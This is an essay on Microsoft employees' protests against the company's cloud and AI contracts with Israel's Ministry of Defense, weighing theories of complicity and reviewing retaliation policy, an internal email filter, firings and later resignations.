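Amnesty has now checked technical records of a related system that Palestinians use in daily life, which strengthens the part of the email about the population registry. The complainants also warn that the app could allow round-the-clock tracking, but they describe this as a high-risk capability, not proven use, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026). Microsoft replied that it took the allegations seriously and would look into them. It added that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor customers' workloads.

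European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its annual turnover for some privacy violations, as Yakın Doğu Haber's *Sızdırılan belgeler Microsoft'un İsrail'in gözetleme altyapısındaki rolünü ortaya çıkardı* (2026) notes. Based on Microsoft's revenue for the financial year in which Agrawal resigned, the maximum fine would be about $11.3 billion, roughly 85 times the $133 million contract. But the regulators would be ruling on whether Microsoft processed personal data lawfully, so a fine would not establish that the company was complicit in apartheid or war crimes.

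Some shareholders have also pressed the company. In December 2025, a proposal for a report on how well Microsoft's human rights checks work failed with over 26% of the vote. Investors with more than $300 million in shares filed a similar one for the annual meeting on 8 December 2026. The new proposal, published by IPJC (2026), would not require Microsoft to end any contract. It also overstates what the company has admitted, by saying that Microsoft "confirmed" in June 2026 that its cloud held mass surveillance data and that this led it to end a contract. Microsoft had confirmed only elements of the story, and it disabled the services more than eight months before June.

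On the eve of that meeting, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning letter, a year after their first. In Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), they argue there is a "reasonable and credible basis" to conclude that the company's contracts contribute to genocide and war crimes. They want Microsoft to publish its full findings on Unit 8200 and open an independent investigation into all its contracts with the Israeli government that may contribute to serious violations of international law.

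## Are all employees responsible, and what should they do?

Even if Microsoft is complicit, at least in the mass recording of Palestinians' calls, it doesn't follow that everyone who works there is. What is true of a company need not be true of each employee. A firm can be bankrupt, for example, while its staff are solvent. Agrawal therefore needs to explain why responsibility passes to people who had no say in the contracts.

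Agrawal gives her reason only briefly, writing that "our labor is tacit support". Ibtihal Aboussad explained the reasoning in her own email, which The Verge printed in full in *Microsoft employee disrupts 50th anniversary and calls AI boss ‘war profiteer’*. She argued that even work unrelated to the contract benefits Microsoft and allows it to take the contract on, and that part of every employee's salary, "no matter how small", comes from genocide.

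That part is very small. The reported Ministry of Defense contract brought in about 0.016% of Microsoft's revenue, which corresponds to roughly $30 of a $200,000 engineer's annual pay. Microsoft's total business with the ministry was larger, but even ten times the contract's revenue would correspond to only about $300. The United States gives Israel $3.8 billion a year in military aid under a 2016 agreement, roughly 0.05% of federal spending, so an engineer who pays $40,000 in federal tax contributes about $20 of it. It matters that she can leave her job more easily than she can stop paying tax, but if money alone made her complicit, nearly every American taxpayer would be complicit too.

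### What philosophers require for complicity

Agrawal could draw a better argument from the philosopher Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000). One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even with one fewer. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, no airman was responsible for the burning. Kutz rejects that conclusion and argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, regardless of how much difference that part makes.

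On this view Agrawal has to show that an engineer meant to take part in the relevant project, which is much harder than showing that the engineer's code mattered, something she no longer needs to do. The airmen over Dresden knew that their joint task was to bomb the city, but someone who works on Excel has joined a project to make and sell spreadsheets. The Excel engineer also takes part in Microsoft's business as a whole, which includes its work for the ministry, but that is a weak connection to recording phone calls in Gaza.

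In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to a wrong and knows, or should know, that she is doing so, even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose. This makes more people complicit than requiring a shared purpose would, but Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. How complicit someone is depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly she acted, how much she contributed, and whether she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

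Agrawal's claim about all employees also faces what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials shape a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson asked whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them, rather than blaming only the person at the top or everyone collectively. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), because many people build the parts of a system and often nobody is accountable for the whole.

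Agrawal's statement that "we are all complicit" is close to the collective answer that Thompson rejected. She uses the same word for an executive who approved the contract and someone who tests Minecraft.

### Three engineers compared

Three hypothetical Microsoft engineers in April 2025 have all read the email and the press reports behind it. The first works inside an Israeli intelligence unit and helps run its surveillance system. The second writes storage software for all of Azure's customers, and the third works on Excel.

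| | Works inside the unit | General Azure developer | Excel engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the customer and probably the system's purpose | Knows that the army is a customer, but not what it stores | Knows only what the press has reported |
| Causal contribution | Builds or repairs this particular system | Maintains a service that this system and many others need | Adds to general revenue and makes office software the ministry may use |
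| Power to change the outcome | Can refuse, report or delay the work | Can press managers, but can't withhold the service from one customer | Can speak up or leave |
| Complicity | Strong | Weak to moderate | Very weak, perhaps none |

If the surveillance is wrong, the first engineer is complicit on any of these accounts. The New Arab reports that there are people like her, because some highly classified units need Microsoft employees with security clearances to approve and oversee their services. Nobody has published how many there are. They are probably hard to replace, which gives each of them more power than most engineers have.

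The second engineer is the hardest case. Her code helps keep the recordings available, but she can't write storage software that accepts hospital records and refuses intercepted calls. Aboussad was somewhere between these two engineers. She worked on transcription, which the army reportedly uses on intercepted calls, and wrote that nobody had told her Microsoft would sell her work to the Israeli military. Her ignorance excused her only until she learned of the sale.

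If the Excel engineer counts as complicit, the word is too broad to help much in deciding what to do. She may still have a duty to act, because she can question executives and talk to colleagues in ways that an outsider can't. Microsoft's current human rights statement lists employees first among those who "share this responsibility" for making sure its business respects human rights. This is a responsibility to prevent harm, and people can have it without being to blame for any. Agrawal could have based her whole appeal on that responsibility and left out the claim that everyone is complicit.

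### Objections to blaming the engineers

A common objection is that cloud services are general-purpose, and nobody blames a power company's engineers for everything its customers do with electricity. This is a good defence of a developer who works on Azure, and an even better one of an engineer who works on Excel. It is a weaker defence of Microsoft, because a supplier that adapts a general product to one customer is more responsible for how that customer uses it. Microsoft sold the ministry thousands of hours of engineering support and gave Unit 8200 its own segregated area of Azure.

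Engineers are also replaceable. If one resigns, Microsoft can usually hire another, and the contract continues. Kutz's Dresden example counts against using this as an excuse, since each airman was replaceable too. But replaceability still matters when an employee is deciding what to do. If the Excel engineer resigned quietly, she would no longer be part of the business, but her resignation would have almost no effect on Gaza.

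The same problem arises for Microsoft as a whole, because the ministry reportedly planned to move the disabled archive's data to a competitor. Ending the contracts might therefore achieve less than Agrawal hoped. It would still delay the army and leave it with fewer suppliers, and no supplier would ever stop if each used the others as an excuse.

A third defence is that the customer decides how to use the service. This is true, which is why the charge is complicity rather than direct wrongdoing. The customer's choice usually makes the helper less to blame than the wrongdoer, but it doesn't clear a helper who knew what the wrongdoer would do. Microsoft can hardly rely on this defence, since its terms prohibit some uses and it disabled services over such uses. When Smith told employees about that decision, he wrote that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers".

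### Staying at a company you think is complicit

If working for Microsoft makes people complicit, Agrawal's advice to those who can't leave looks odd, because she is telling them to protest while continuing the work that makes them complicit.

Lepora and Goodin argue that helping wrongdoers counts against an act but can be outweighed by the good it does. They discuss the camps that housed Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, where the people who had organized the killing held power and took some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left in late 1994, while other sections stayed longer to treat refugees. By the same reasoning, an employee could admit some complicity and stay at Microsoft because she can do more good inside the company. If she has contributed strongly to the wrongdoing, signing one petition is unlikely to outweigh that.

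Aboussad avoids the problem by telling colleagues that they would be complicit "if you do nothing". This suits the Excel engineer, whose main failing would be silence, but not the engineer inside the military unit, whose work helps the unit just as much after she signs a petition. She should stop doing that work, but neither Agrawal's email nor Aboussad's suggests refusing a task or moving to another team. The omission is surprising because a transfer would let many of the most involved employees end their direct contribution and keep their salaries.

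Some evidence suggests that employee pressure can change what Microsoft does. Aboussad wrote that the company had dropped AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition startup, after protests by employees and others. Grist describes employees' years-long effort to challenge Microsoft's work for oil and gas producers. People familiar with such campaigns told Grist that employee pressure had encouraged the company to set ambitious climate goals in 2020. But Alpine, one of the effort's leaders, eventually resigned in disappointment. Employees may find it easier to persuade Microsoft to make a new commitment than to give up a customer.

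### What the email asks colleagues to do

Agrawal makes five requests of people who stay:

- sign the campaign's petition, titled "We will not write code that kills", and join the campaign
- reply in the email thread and urge the leadership to drop the contracts
- keep urging senior leaders to do so at every opportunity
- talk to co-workers, many of whom may not know about the contracts
- forward the email to anyone who might benefit from it

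All of these are forms of speech, and none requires much time or technical access. They are sensible requests for a campaign that is still small. Windows Central's *Is my work killing kids?* reported in May 2025 that over 1,500 employees had signed the petition, which is less than 1% of Microsoft's workforce.

In interviews later that month, Agrawal told Democracy Now! that people willing to take more risk should demand that their workplaces divest from Israel and should refuse to let their labor support the war. She said those who couldn't take risks could still help, even by making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich for a mutual aid effort. When the interviewer asked about international workers, Agrawal acknowledged that many people would be risking "their jobs, their families, their homes". She also told TRT World that people could take part without putting themselves "in the line of fire".

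Adjusting the advice to each person's risk improves on the email, and it fits Thompson's view that compulsion can excuse. An engineer whose right to live in the country depends on her job has a much better reason to keep quiet than one with savings and citizenship. But Agrawal considers only how much people have to lose and doesn't ask more of those who contribute more. An engineer who maintains a surveillance system could follow her advice by making sandwiches while continuing to maintain the system.

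She also told The New Arab that Microsoft should either be open about being a weapons manufacturer and "let people consent to giving their labour", or live up to its stated values. This argument doesn't assume that everyone is complicit. An employee who contributes almost nothing to a military project may still be entitled to know about it before she decides where to work.

### Whether the human rights statement protects protesters

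Agrawal was right that Microsoft's human rights statement prohibits retaliation. It bans "any form of retaliation" against people who complain or ask questions about human rights. The ban appears in a passage about grievances, just before a list of confidential ways to raise them.

The clause fits most of her five requests well. An employee who asks an executive about the contracts is raising a human rights question. The clause probably doesn't cover interrupting an event, because Microsoft can punish the interruption without punishing the complaint. The fair test is whether the company would treat someone the same way for interrupting over an unrelated issue, such as parking. O'Brien reported that after the anniversary protest, Microsoft said it offers many ways to be heard but asks employees not to cause "a business disruption". In its termination letter, Microsoft told Aboussad that she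 could have gone to a manager confidentially.

Agrawal didn't mention a different clause that would have helped her more. In it, Microsoft promises not to tolerate retaliation against human rights defenders, including those who use their freedom of expression and peaceful assembly "to challenge or protest aspects of our own business". An older version of Microsoft's statement contains both clauses, so neither was a response to the 2025 protests. A protester could reasonably argue that the second clause covers a peaceful interruption, and Microsoft could answer that freedom of assembly doesn't normally include taking over someone else's meeting. Microsoft has the stronger argument, but a company that promises to respect protest against itself should expect some of it to be inconvenient.

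The campaign's main reply is that the quieter routes didn't work. Abdo Mohamed told The New Arab that someone got links to its internal petition taken down by filing a ticket in a category meant for major outages, and that executives didn't answer questions even when colleagues had voted them to the top. Hossam Nasr said that before he was fired he had lost his bonus and pay rise and been barred from posting on internal platforms. These are the organizers' own accounts. If Microsoft did punish Nasr for raising the issue, that would be a much clearer breach of its promise than cutting Agrawal's notice short.

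Colleagues would therefore have been unwise to rely heavily on the statement, a company policy that Microsoft interprets for itself. Employees who trusted Agrawal's summary might have thought they were safer than they were.

In autumn 2025, Microsoft added a safer route, an internal reporting channel called Trusted Technology Review. HR Grapevine's *Microsoft launches new tool for employees to report tech misuse concerns* (2025) described it as an attempt to quell the more disruptive protests. Microsoft says employees can use it to anonymously report practices that may violate company policy. It would suit an engineer who discovers that a customer is storing intercepted calls, but it is much less useful to someone who thinks Microsoft's policies permit too much.

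### What colleagues did next

Agrawal told Democracy Now! that some employees refused to work in the week after the protest and put messages of refusal in their status lines. She did not say how many, and she described the refusals as a response to a call from Gaza for a strike as well as to Microsoft's conduct.

The best evidence that the protest changed someone's mind comes from Joe Lopez, a firmware engineer who had worked on Azure hardware for four years. In May 2025 he interrupted Satya Nadella's keynote at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference, and then emailed thousands of colleagues. In the text that Windows Central published, he described seeing Aboussad and Agrawal disrupt the anniversary event and asking himself, "Is my work killing kids?" He started reading the press reports, and the company's denial that month pushed him further. He mentions the disruption but not Agrawal's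 email, so the email may not have influenced him.

Microsoft fired Lopez. Protesters disrupted at least three executives' talks at the conference, according to Fortune (2025).

That same week, employees found that Microsoft was blocking internal emails containing words such as "Palestine", "Gaza" and "genocide". In *Microsoft is reducing ‘politically focused emails’*, a spokesperson told Nolan (2025) that people had sent messages to tens of thousands of employees and that the company was trying to reduce those reaching staff who had not opted in. That aim is reasonable, but the filter seems to have gone well beyond it. The Intercept reported that the filter caught all emails mentioning Palestine, not just mass mailings. The campaign said that some messages, including ones that mentioned Agrawal, took 24 hours or more to arrive and others never did, while the spelling "P4lestine" got through,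 as The Washington Times (2025) noted.

A filter like this directly interferes with Agrawal's call to action, since she had asked people to reply, write to leaders and forward her message. It also didn't work very well. The Verge's *Microsoft employee bypasses ‘Palestine’ block to email thousands of staff in protest* reported that another mass email got past it within days.

In August 2025 the campaign moved on to occupying Microsoft's property, setting up an encampment at the Redmond headquarters that it called a "Liberated Zone", The Real News reported. Later that month seven people staged a sit-in in Brad Smith's office. Police arrested Agrawal, Nasr and Lopez there along with two current employees, Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli, according to Ferra.ru's *Microsoft уволила двух сотрудников за «захват» офиса президента компании* (2025) ("Microsoft fired two employees for 'seizing' the company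 president's office"). Microsoft fired Hattle and Fameli for serious violations of its policies and code of conduct. LeadDev's *Why did Microsoft just fire employee protesters?* (2025) reported that Microsoft had fired four employees over protests on company premises.

Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's services a month after the sit-in. Campaigners plausibly added to the pressure, but Smith said The Guardian's report on the phone calls prompted the review that led to the decision.

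Other employees resigned much as Agrawal did. Maryam Shalaby, a software engineer in Cairo, resigned in June 2025 with a company-wide email (Siasat, *Egyptian engineer resigns from Microsoft to protest firm’s role in Gaza crisis*). That October, Scott Sutfin-Glowski, a principal software engineer with 13 years at the company, wrote to thousands of colleagues that Microsoft was enabling "the worst atrocities of our time" (Mukesh, 2025, *Microsoft Engineer Quits After 13 Years*).

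The protests continued in 2026. Workers disrupted Build on 2 and 3 June for the third year in a row, according to The Arab Daily News' *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (2026). Later that month Nour, who worked at a Microsoft data centre in northern Italy, resigned and emailed thousands of colleagues. Domani's *La protesta pro Gaza di un lavoratore Microsoft* ("A Microsoft worker's pro-Gaza protest") reported that the campaign supported him. He told colleagues that they build Microsoft's technology and so have "the power and the responsibility", as Ynet quoted him in Hebrew. In August, a year after the encampment, organizers were still demanding that Microsoft cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

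None of this shows that Agrawal's email caused the later resignations. The similar format may instead come from the campaign, which helped write both April emails and later supported Nour.
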